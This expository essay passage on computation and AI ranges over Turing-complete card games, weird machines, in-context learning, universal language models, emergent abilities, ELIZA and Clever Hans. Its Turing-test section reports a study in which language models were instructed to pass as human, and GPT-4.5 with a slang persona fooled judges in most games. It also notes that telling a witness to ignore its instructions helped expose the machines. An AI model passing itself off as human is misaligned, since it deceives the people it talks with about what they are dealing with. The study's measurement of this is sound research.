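The head is now over the Basilisk, and the cell it has left, which holds a Sliver, is immediately to its right.

The rule cards for the two states alternate, with one set active each turn. A step lasts three turns if the machine needs to change state. Otherwise, Alice has an extra card to play and the step lasts four, so the right set of rules is always active when she next plays Infest. Other cards remove every choice from both players. Alice wins if and only if the Turing machine halts, so even two players who could see every card and had no decisions left would have no general method for finding out who will win.

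Dalaklis and Fields (2026), in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, got a similar result in a newer game with just under 1,000 cards, compared with more than 20,000 in Magic. However, their construction requires a player to choose each move according to a fixed strategy, and it assumes that the opponent does not interfere. The rules of Riftbound therefore determine less of the computation than the rules of Magic do.

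### Weird machines

Security researchers use the term "weird machine" for a computer built from another system's unintended behaviour. Its parts may be side effects or mistakes that would be harmless on their own. One of Branwen's examples is the Game Boy game Pokémon Yellow, which contains a memory error. A player can use the error to write a new program into the console's memory by walking around and buying items in the right order.

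Weird machines matter for security because a system meant only to process data, such as pictures or documents, may end up running programs for whoever sent the data. One defence is to design input formats that are too limited to express a general program. These formats are less flexible, but engineers can then prove useful things about every possible input, such as that the system will always finish processing it.

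### Memory, speed and input

Strictly speaking, no physical device is universal, because a universal machine can use any amount of memory and a real device has a limited amount. Engineers usually ignore this limit. Jones (2023), in *What does it mean to be 'Turing complete'?*, writes that the small processor on an Arduino hobby board can compute everything that an Intel desktop chip can, given enough time and memory. But the memory limit sometimes matters a great deal. A JPEG XL picture file can run Rule 110 with 50 bytes, but the format appears to cut pictures into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side, which severely limits what the rule can compute.

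Slowness can matter just as much. For decades the smallest known universal machines were exponentially slower than the machines they imitated, because they stored the contents of a tape as tally marks. Contents that take up 50 binary digits could need about a quadrillion marks. Neary and Woods found a faster method, which imitates $t$ steps in a time of the order of $t^4 (\log t)^2$. Some other constructions are still far too slow to use. Kleine-Büning and Ottmann designed a machine that moves over a patterned surface without ever writing on it, so it has almost no memory except the position of its head. Its slowdown is doubly exponential, meaning that it grows like $2^{2^n}$, which passes $10^{19}$ when $n$ is only 6. With a slowdown like this, the ability to do a task in principle has no practical value.

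A universal device also needs some way to receive a program. A washing machine may contain a processor that is universal apart from its limited memory. But if its program is on a chip that nobody can rewrite and its only inputs are a dial and some buttons, the owner can't give it a new program, so the washing machine as a whole isn't universal. Turing's wheel can't be universal either, since it has only three positions and nowhere to store a description of another machine.

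The handheld is a harder case. Its joystick could deliver a program, since a long enough series of pushes can encode any text. But the handheld would also have to store the pushes and later follow them as instructions, and the program as described uses them only to move the bat. The handheld is therefore very unlikely to be universal, even with more memory. The designer's intentions do not settle the matter, though, because the rules of Magic were not meant for general computation either, yet they allow it.

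### Does the ability lie in the input?

An obvious objection is that the new ability came from whoever wrote the input. Churchill and his colleagues worked out an ingenious arrangement of cards, and the game merely proceeded by its rules.

The objection that the user does all the work is sometimes right. Suppose someone claims that a doorbell can test whether a number is prime, but to use it you have to work out whether the number is prime and press the button only if it is. To exclude such cases, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, require that translating the problem into the system's terms, and translating the answer back, be simpler than the computation credited to the system. The doorbell fails this test. They show that Rule 110 passes it, because the translation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

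Some cases are disputed. Wolfram offered $25,000 for settling whether a certain Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal, and an undergraduate, Alex Smith, won with a proof that it is. Smith's proof, published as *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine* (2020), requires an elaborate infinite pattern on the tape before the machine starts. Wolfram, in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved*, argues that this is acceptable because setting up the pattern does not take universal computation. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that similar reasoning would make a weaker kind of machine universal, which mathematicians know it is not. Smith replied that someone would have to keep restarting the weaker machine by hand, while his restarts by itself.

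If the translation is simple, the objection seems to be about who deserves the credit. The programmer of a universal machine supplies the method, but the machine must be able to carry out whatever method it receives. Most devices lack that ability. A doorbell, for example, can't do long division, however we describe what it does. A cook who can follow any recipe has an ability that someone who can only make toast lacks, even if neither has ever invented a dish. The earlier definition of a capability covers any input that arrives through the device's own channels, whoever thought of it. Branwen's catalogue leaves out cases where players turn Super Mario World into another game by loading the new program from extra hardware, though it describes this distinction as debatable.

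On that definition, any two universal devices have the same capabilities, apart from differences in memory and speed, so a list of capabilities wouldn't help anyone choose between them. But the devices still differ in how hard it is to find the right input. To give Magic a new task, Churchill and his colleagues needed 36 reworded cards and years of work on earlier versions, while the owner of a phone only has to install an app.

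## Can a trained network take on new tasks after its weights are frozen?

A user can give a language model a new task just by describing it. Suppose someone types "cold soup: bad; friendly waiter: good; burnt toast:" and the model continues with "bad". Its makers trained it to predict the next word of a text, but two examples are enough to make it sort comments into good and bad. Researchers call it in-context learning when a network performs a new task from examples or instructions in its input while its weights stay the same. The examples change the model's state but not its program, just as the joystick movements do in the handheld game.

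In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. With a few solved sums in its input, GPT-3 could often add three-digit numbers, which was remarkable at the time but is now routine. Users today mostly supply instructions and documents instead of solved examples. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) mentions a typical case, in which a model writes a new file for a software project in the style of the existing files.

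Models have more trouble when the input contains knowledge that is new to them. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material that could not have been in the models' training data. The best model in February 2026, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models may well do better. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, tried twelve ways of helping models find and check the relevant passages, and none helped much. The difficulty seems to be that the material contains its own rules about formats and completeness. About three-quarters of these requirements were missing from the users' questions, though nearly all of them were somewhere in the material.

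### One step of gradient descent

One explanation for how a network can learn without changing its weights is that the fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure on the examples in the input. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked this out in full for a simple case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the usual name for the training procedure described earlier.

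Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ and the task is to find a rule $y = wx$ that fits them. The error of a guess $w$ is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2$$

Start from $w = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$. The result is $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. Writing $r$ for $\eta/N$, the prediction for a new number $x$ is

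$$y = r \times \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big) \times x$$

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. If $r$ is 0.2, then $w$ is 2, and the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. This is correct, since both examples follow the rule $y = 2x$.

A network can get the same answer without calculating $w$. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with attention layers, which let each position in a text collect information from other positions. The layer calculates a key and a value for every position, and a query for the position that is collecting. The product of query and key determines how much each value counts. In von Oswald's construction, the key is $x_i$, the value is $y_i$ and the query is the new $x$. For $x = 3$, the first example contributes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and the second contributes 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. The total is 30, and multiplying it by a fixed weight of 0.2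 gives 6.

The rule "multiply by 2" appears nowhere in the layer's weights. If the examples are (1, 5) and (2, 10) instead, the same weights give 0.2 × (15 + 60) = 15, which is correct for $y = 5x$.

A step size of 0.2 happens to be exactly right for examples with inputs 1 and 2. With $r = 0.1$, one step on the original examples gives $w = 1$ and a prediction of only 3. Each layer takes one step, so a second layer can reduce the remaining errors, which are 1 and 2. It adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5 to $w$ and raises the prediction to 4.5. A third layer would raise it to 5.25.

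This construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer on random problems of this kind, never using the same one twice. The trained weights matched the construction, apart from differences of scale that cancel out. Networks with several layers learned a somewhat better procedure than plain gradient descent. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews the theory, later work proved that the best weights for a layer of this kind carry out one gradient step, adjusted to the typical spread of the inputs.

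### Learning a task or recognising one

These networks differ from a chatbot in important ways. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, the part of standard attention that turns match scores into shares that add up to 1. They also trained their networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models train on ordinary text. They expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

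Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the account with LLaMA-7B, a real language model, and found that the two behaved differently, for example when the order of the examples changed. In the formula above, the order makes no difference because the formula is a sum.

The main rival explanation is that the model recognises a task from its training. The internet is full of comments with verdicts attached, so "cold soup: bad" may only indicate which familiar task to perform. If so, giving a model examples would select something it can already do rather than program it to do something new. Some evidence supports this explanation. When researchers scrambled the labels in the examples, marking some good comments as bad and some bad ones as good, models still did better than one would expect if they relied on the examples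 alone.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found both processes inside the same models. They studied six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Each attention layer in these models has several heads, which each do their own matching and collecting. Some heads push the model towards the set of possible answers, so that it continues with "good" or "bad" rather than "Tuesday". Others push it towards the right answer within the set. The heads that were best at one of these jobs were mostly not the best at the other.

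Yang and colleagues also found that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, mainly help the model recognise the possible answers. Many researchers had thought these heads were central to in-context learning. On average, the top tenth of induction heads ranked at about the top fifth for recognition but only about halfway down for picking the right answer. Recognising the possible answers is narrower than remembering a whole task from training, so the finding only partly supports the rival explanation.

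Training may even reward recognising familiar tasks at the expense of learning new ones. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* describes simple learners, which are not full neural networks, trained on 16 different rules. As the amount of training data grew, they first learned the average of the 16 rules, then approached a general method that also worked on new rules. With still more data, they memorised the 16 rules and got worse at new ones. They moved away from the general method because, when every training problem follows one of 16 rules, the best strategy is to work out which one applies. A language model trains on vastly more than 16 tasks, which should make memorising them all much harder, but it is unclear how far the comparison holds.

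A task can also be new even when all its parts are familiar. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, note that existing theory mostly treats in-context learning as identifying a task already seen in training. They extend the theory to unfamiliar tasks that a plan can divide into familiar ones. That would cover many tasks, since most programs are also new arrangements of familiar steps.

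Another group of experiments tests whether a model can use something it has just worked out from its input. Researchers place words on a hidden 4 × 4 grid and show the model a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. The model's internal numbers come to reflect the grid's layout, though the input never describes it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models mostly failed to use this map for tasks such as finding the word two steps to the right of a given one. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did better than models with openly available weights, especially when the words were in a line instead of a grid. A reply in September, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), found that models could solve such problems when given worked demonstrations. The number of demonstrations did not affect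 how well the map formed, so they seem to help models use it.

Small networks can learn rules that are new to them after their weights are frozen, by a method that researchers can write down. Large models mix this kind of learning with recognition of tasks they met in training, and nobody can yet say how much of their success on a given task comes from recognition.

### A language model as a universal machine

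Frozen language models can in principle carry out any computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved this for gemini-1.5-pro-001, a Google model, by making it simulate a universal machine.

They used a Lag system, a relative of the tag systems that Cook used for Rule 110. It consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds the output of the matching rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is ABC and the rule for AB gives D, the next string is BCD. A rule that adds back the symbol about to be deleted moves that symbol to the end, so repeating this eventually brings every part of the memory to the front. Most rules add one symbol, which keeps the string the same length, but a few add two, which lets the memory grow.

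Schuurmans and colleagues translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, the last in the table of small machines above, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. They then developed a single prompt to put in front of every pair of symbols. They set the model to choose its most likely output every time, so that the same input always gave the same result, and checked that it applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Because no other cases can arise, the model will imitate the universal machine without error for as long as someone keeps it running.

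A chatbot normally reads the text so far and adds the next word. In the proof, the model reads from the beginning of a string that may be too long for it to take in at once, and its output goes at the end. Ordinary code has to store the string and move the reading position. This code makes no decisions, but without it the model would have limited memory.

In a follow-up, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the list to 1,857 rules and repeated the proof with a Llama 4 model from Meta. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. No English prompt would work on such a network, so they trained separate small networks to find a code for the symbols. With the right code, the random network gave the correct output for every rule. This worked for several types of network above a certain size. They conclude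 that training improves a language model's "programmability", or how easily someone can find an input that produces the behaviour they want, but is not the source of its computational power.

Finding the code required all 1,857 correct answers, but once found, it stays the same for every computation and translates one symbol at a time. The translation is therefore much simpler than the computations themselves, which weakens the objection that the code does the computing instead of the network. The result seems to meet the condition that ruled out the prime-testing doorbell. It also shows that universality is little evidence of a language model's usefulness. Lewandowski and colleagues correctly point out that when a model fails at a task, the cause may be the prompt and not a basic limit on what the model can compute, but this also applies to a random network and to Magic: The Gathering.

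### New functions from small files

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that gives a frozen network new tasks through extra weights as well as text. It makes small programs for jobs that are easy to describe but hard to write rules for, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. The user writes a description of the job. A model with 4 billion weights restates it clearly and adds a few examples, and a second model of the same size produces a file of extra weights. The frozen network, a model with 0.6 billion weights that can run on a laptop, then does the job using the restated description and the file.

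The file works by addition. Where the small model has a large table of weights $W$, the file supplies two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, and the model calculates with

$$W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a thickness of 64, as in this system, the two thin tables together hold only 128,000. One file adds about 38.5 million weights in all and takes up 23 megabytes.

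On the paper's own test of such jobs, the small model gave exactly the right output 9.84% of the time with only a written prompt. With the added files it scored 73.78%, slightly better than the 68.70% that a model from the same family with 32 billion weights scored with a written prompt. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, the larger model led by about one percentage point, which suggests that the two are roughly level. Some of the improvement came from the training data, ten million examples of similar jobs. But retraining the whole small model on the same data, without a separate file for each job, raised its score to only 58.40%.

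Whether the same program does every job depends on what one counts as the device. The small model's own weights, $W$, never change, but it calculates with $W + BA$, which differs from job to job. If the device is the bare network, which takes in only text, then each file modifies the program. If it is the laptop with the software that loads the files, then the files are input, and the software is as fixed as the table of a universal machine.

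An earlier version of the system falls somewhere between these descriptions. It left the weights unchanged and loaded ready-made numbers into the attention layers' working memory, as if the model had already processed some text. Strictly speaking, this changes only the state. This method scored 50.4%, while added weights in a file of the same size scored 56.5% and a written prompt scored 9.8%. The frozen network could evidently do much more than the prompt brought out, though the numbers need not correspond to any text a person could type. The system was trained to write such files, whereas some models can write other networks' weights without any known training for it.

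### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers have generally found that larger language models predict text better, and that the improvement is smooth enough to forecast. Particular abilities seemed harder to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores jumped.

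Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability $p^5$:

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
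|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the whole answer right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

The top row rises steadily, while the bottom row stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for correct digits, scores on addition problems improved gradually, although other scientists told Quanta Magazine (2024) that this did not fully rule out emergence.

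Wei and colleagues had already accepted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but they pointed out that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Multiple-choice scores are still all-or-nothing for each question, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced them with the probability a model gave to the correct choice. The jump remained, and it came when the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

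Later experiments suggest that chance plays a large part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, changing only the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that failed, with few in between, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. No network below a minimum size succeeded, but above it the proportion of successful networks rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they may see a sudden jump when one model happens to fail and the next size up happens to succeed.

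In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a network when its ability jumps. They used copies saved during the training of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it abruptly, at different points in training. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned it. The jump came when certain attention heads learned which positions to attend to. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns from just after the jump on the copy saved just before it, most of the ability appeared early.

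The choice of metric can't easily explain that result, because the researchers produced the ability by changing the network, not the scoring. The 2023 reply still accounts for some of the reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, largely agrees and adds that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change inside the model.

### Not designed in, or not predictable?

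Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow, and others if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. An ability can meet one definition without meeting the other.

GPT-3 can pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Nobody programmed this ability, called in-context learning, and GPT-3's training rewarded only correct guesses about the next word. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that such training should be expected to produce it. Training texts come from many different sources, and a model that uses the earlier part of a text to work out what kind of text it is will predict the rest better. From this they derived how quickly a model's errors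 should fall as it processes more of a text, and experiments on artificial data matched their prediction. Their argument covers material similar to the training data, so it does not establish what a model will do with a task unlike any in that data.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, trained networks specifically to do addition, but at many sizes nobody could predict whether a particular network would be able to do the longer sums.

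Predictability also depends on what one measures. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random choices, and watched for an attention head that attends to the previous word, which induction heads depend on. From the time this head formed, Howe could closely forecast when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns, typically with about 15% of training still to go before it did. To use this method, one must know which ability to look for and which internal change comes before it. Howe does not claim that it works for the largest models.

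Nobody had that kind of knowledge about GPT-3 in 2020. Even its largest version did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training might be the cause, and proposed building a different type of model. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights and the same basic design, later passed the test, as Wei and colleagues recount.

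## How easily does a simple program pass for one that understands?

Language models answer in fluent sentences, and many people take this as a sign that the models understand what they read. In the 1960s some people thought the same about ELIZA, a far simpler program. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it to hold typed conversations and named it after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a lady.

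### How ELIZA works

The ELIZA program only cuts sentences up and puts them back together. A separate file, called a script, lists the words to look for and the replies to make. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who turns patients' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) printed the script in *ELIZA*, so anyone can work out the replies by hand.

His sample conversation includes the sentence "My mother takes care of me." ELIZA handles it like this:

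1. It looks up each word in the script, from left to right, and swaps the pronouns as it goes. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", which gives "your mother takes care of you".
2. It picks the keyword with the highest rank. Here that is "my", with rank 2. If the sentence had contained "alike", which has rank 10, ELIZA would have used the rules for "alike" instead.
3. It tries the keyword's decomposition patterns in order. The first pattern for "my" is: any words, "your", any words, a family word, any words. The script labels "mother" as a family word, so the pattern fits. The fourth part of the sentence is "mother" and the fifth is "takes care of you".
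4. It fills in a reassembly template. Each pattern has several, which ELIZA uses in rotation. An earlier remark about the user's mother had used up "tell me more about your family", so the next one is "who else in your family", followed by the fifth part.

The reply, "Who else in your family takes care of you", sounds attentive, but the same template would have turned "My brother was born two minutes before me" into "Who else in your family was born two minutes before you".

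The most impressive reply comes at the end of the conversation. The user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The apparent connection between two parts of her story does not come from the word "bullies", which is not a keyword. When "my" is the top keyword in a sentence, ELIZA stores a reworded copy of the sentence. When it later finds no keyword, it sometimes prints the oldest stored copy and otherwise prints a stock remark such as "please go on".

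Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. A program that gives the same reply gets credit for understanding because the patient makes the same assumption about it.

### The users and the lost code

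Weizenbaum reported that it was very hard to convince some people that ELIZA was not human. He recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

This anecdote may not show what Weizenbaum thought it did. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them. The sample conversation is also not a plain transcript. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares several versions, including a hand-edited one from 1965 in which the user hopes to get along with her father and never mentions her mother. The project thinks Weizenbaum probably combined several conversations.

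Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret machines, though Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments he planned. In a sarcastic 1962 article, Weizenbaum had already proposed measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fools by the time they take to catch on.

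For decades people knew ELIZA mainly through copies, because the original code was missing. In 2021 Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout of it among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running in December 2024 on software that imitates the original computer (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). Given the 1966 script, it reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the recovered version lacked a feature that Weizenbaum had described. So the program's rules did produce the replies, even if Weizenbaum altered the user's lines.

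The code also had a teaching mode, which Weizenbaum had barely mentioned, that lets a user add or change rules during a conversation. The program crashes on numbers, as in "you are 999 today", and the team thinks this fault would have been very hard to find just by reading the code. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five versions of ELIZA and list scripts for other purposes, including one for teaching mathematics. ELIZA was therefore more flexible than its copies suggest, but the DOCTOR script still works exactly as described above.

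### A Turing test with ELIZA in it

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, compared ELIZA with modern language models. They ran the study with 126 psychology undergraduates, then replicated it with 158 online workers. Participants took turns as the judge and as the person being questioned. In each game, the judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person.

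All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, two of them also had a persona to adopt, that of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know a great deal. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, over 1,023 games:

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | All |
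|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of games. Guessing would have produced 50%, so ELIZA failed the test. Even 23% may exaggerate how convincing it was, because the figure would be the same if judges guessed in 46% of games and were right in the rest. But some judges had reasons for choosing ELIZA, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

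The scores are a poor guide to what the machines can do. GPT-4o can summarise a contract or write working code, but it scored no better than a program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given the persona, a paragraph about slang and punctuation. Its weights were the same, and the paragraph is unlikely to have doubled whatever understanding the model has.

The study is more informative about the judges. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. One of the more reliable reasons for a verdict was that the witness didn't know something any AI would know. Judges who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots often were not consistently better than the rest.

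Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which is not the same as intelligence. They also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the results, because to win a game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. Keeping up a persona for five minutes does take abilities that ELIZA lacks, but a trick can also win a comparison if the judges go by slang and typing errors.

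Expert judges do not necessarily do better. In the 1970s, Colby and Hilf reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* that psychiatrists and computer scientists could not tell a program that simulated paranoia from real paranoid patients. The role probably helped the program, because judges would not expect a paranoid patient to give direct answers.

### Clever Hans

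In a conversation, it is hard to separate what the machine contributes from what the person reads into it. Psychologists in Berlin made a similar separation in 1904 when they studied Wilhelm von Osten's horse Hans, who answered arithmetic problems by tapping. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud unlikely, and a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no deliberate signals.

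The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the tapping through experiments reported in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). The investigators changed one thing at a time. In some tests, nobody present knew the answer. In others, the questioner knew it but blinkers kept Hans from seeing him. Hans needed to see a questioner who knew the answer. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, he was right 89% of the time when he could see von Osten and von Osten knew the answer, and 6% of the time when von Osten did not know it.

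Hans was responding to slight movements by von Osten. According to Indiana Public Media, von Osten leaned forward as he asked a question, which started the tapping, and straightened up a little when Hans reached the right number. He didn't know he was doing this. Pfungst then took the horse's part, tapping with his hand until he saw a change in the questioner's face. According to the podcast Skeptoid, he could read all but two of 25 people.

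Von Osten said instead that Hans could tell when questioners did not know the answer, lost respect for them and refused to cooperate. That might explain why Hans failed when nobody knew the answer, but not why he failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner.

Hans had a remarkable ability to notice movements that the circus manager had missed and that later spectators still could not see after learning what to look for. The experiments support a stronger conclusion than ELIZA's conversations do, because they show that Hans was not calculating as well as that his tapping was poor evidence of calculation.

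### Braitenberg's vehicles

Nobody could look inside Hans, but in *Vehicles* (1984) the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary machines whose workings the reader knows completely. Some have just two light sensors at the front, left and right, and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the same side or the opposite side, and light can make the motor run faster or slower.

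Suppose there is a lamp ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right one 4. If light speeds the motors up, let each wheel's speed equal the reading it receives. If light slows them down, let the speed be 10 minus the reading. A vehicle turns towards its slower wheel, so there are four possibilities:

| Wires | Light makes motors | Left wheel | Right wheel | Behaviour | Apparent character |
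|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same side | faster | 6 | 4 | turns away from the lamp and calms down in the dark | fear |
| crossed | faster | 4 | 6 | turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed | aggression |
| same side | slower | 4 | 6 | turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it | love |
| crossed | slower | 6 | 4 | lingers near the lamp, then turns away and leaves | curiosity |

The only difference between the fearful vehicle and the aggressive one in Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* is that the aggressive one's two wires cross. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in a review of the book that people had built very similar machines in the 1940s and 1950s.

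Braitenberg drew a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from such examples. It means that guessing a mechanism from its behaviour is much harder than inventing one that behaves that way, according to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's page about simulating his machines. The inventor can connect two wires and see what happens, but the observer has to choose among all the mechanisms that could produce the same movements, including ones with a map of the room and a memory of past lamps. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes Braitenberg's warning that "we tend to over estimate" a mechanism's complexity when we analyse it.

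An observer who can interfere has an easier job. If you cover the left sensor, the fearful vehicle's left wheel stops and it circles left, while the aggressive vehicle circles right. This reveals the wiring, much as the blinkers revealed Hans's method.

The law generalises from simple machines, and it has limits. Invention is not always downhill, since busy beaver machines have tiny instruction tables and nobody can say what some of them will do. Observers can also greatly underestimate a program. Someone who has just read about ELIZA may well assume that a language model with billions of weights is also matching keywords.

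### How much a short exchange proves

A reply is evidence of understanding only to the extent that a system with understanding is more likely to give it than a system without. In terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the reply with understanding}}{\text{chance of the reply without it}}$$

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a program understands English. You tell it that your mother takes care of you, and it replies sensibly. If a program that understands English would do this 90% of the time and one that doesn't would do it 60% of the time, the reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to only 27%. These numbers are invented, but ELIZA shows that a program that doesn't understand English can still reply sensibly much of the time.

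Better questions let fewer programs without understanding pass. Weizenbaum thought the crucial test was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. His example was a man who says he is not married and later mentions his wife, from which a listener might infer that he is divorced or widowed. If half of the programs with understanding would make this inference, but only 1% of the others would, then making it raises the probability that a program understands from 20% to 93%. However, a programmer who expected the question could write a rule for it, and some philosophers think no behaviour could settle whether a program understands.

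A conversation that a simple program could have produced is weak evidence that the speaker understands, but it is not evidence that the speaker doesn't. We know how little ELIZA does with a sentence because we can read its script, and we could not have learned this from the conversation alone. People who understand also say things that ELIZA could have said. Weizenbaum remarked, in an interview that Shrager quotes, that people at cocktail parties often give suitable answers to things they have not fully understood. In the 2025 study, judges chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 73% of games, and each time they took a real person for the machine.

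## Does it matter how the behaviour is produced?

A short conversation proves little, because a program as simple as ELIZA can get through one. Suppose a machine could reply sensibly for hours to anything anyone typed. Some philosophers would say that it understands, whatever is inside it, and others would want to look inside before deciding. John Searle thought that a machine that was only running a program would not understand, however good the program was.

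### Judging by behaviour

The case for judging machines by what they do starts from how we judge each other. Nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. Turing remarked that instead of arguing about this endlessly, people usually adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. Anyone who accepts a good conversation as evidence that a stranger understands needs a reason to reject the same evidence for a machine.

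Turing intended the conversation in his test to be demanding. He compared it to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion" (discussed in Rapaport 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). An examiner can follow up any answer with a question the candidate did not prepare for.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this attitude into a theory of belief. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several ways to predict what something will do. A physicist could in principle predict an alarm clock from its gears and springs, but most people assume that it works as designed and will ring at the time they set. With a chess computer, it is easier to suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so won't take your knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. He holds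 that a system has beliefs if the method predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs.

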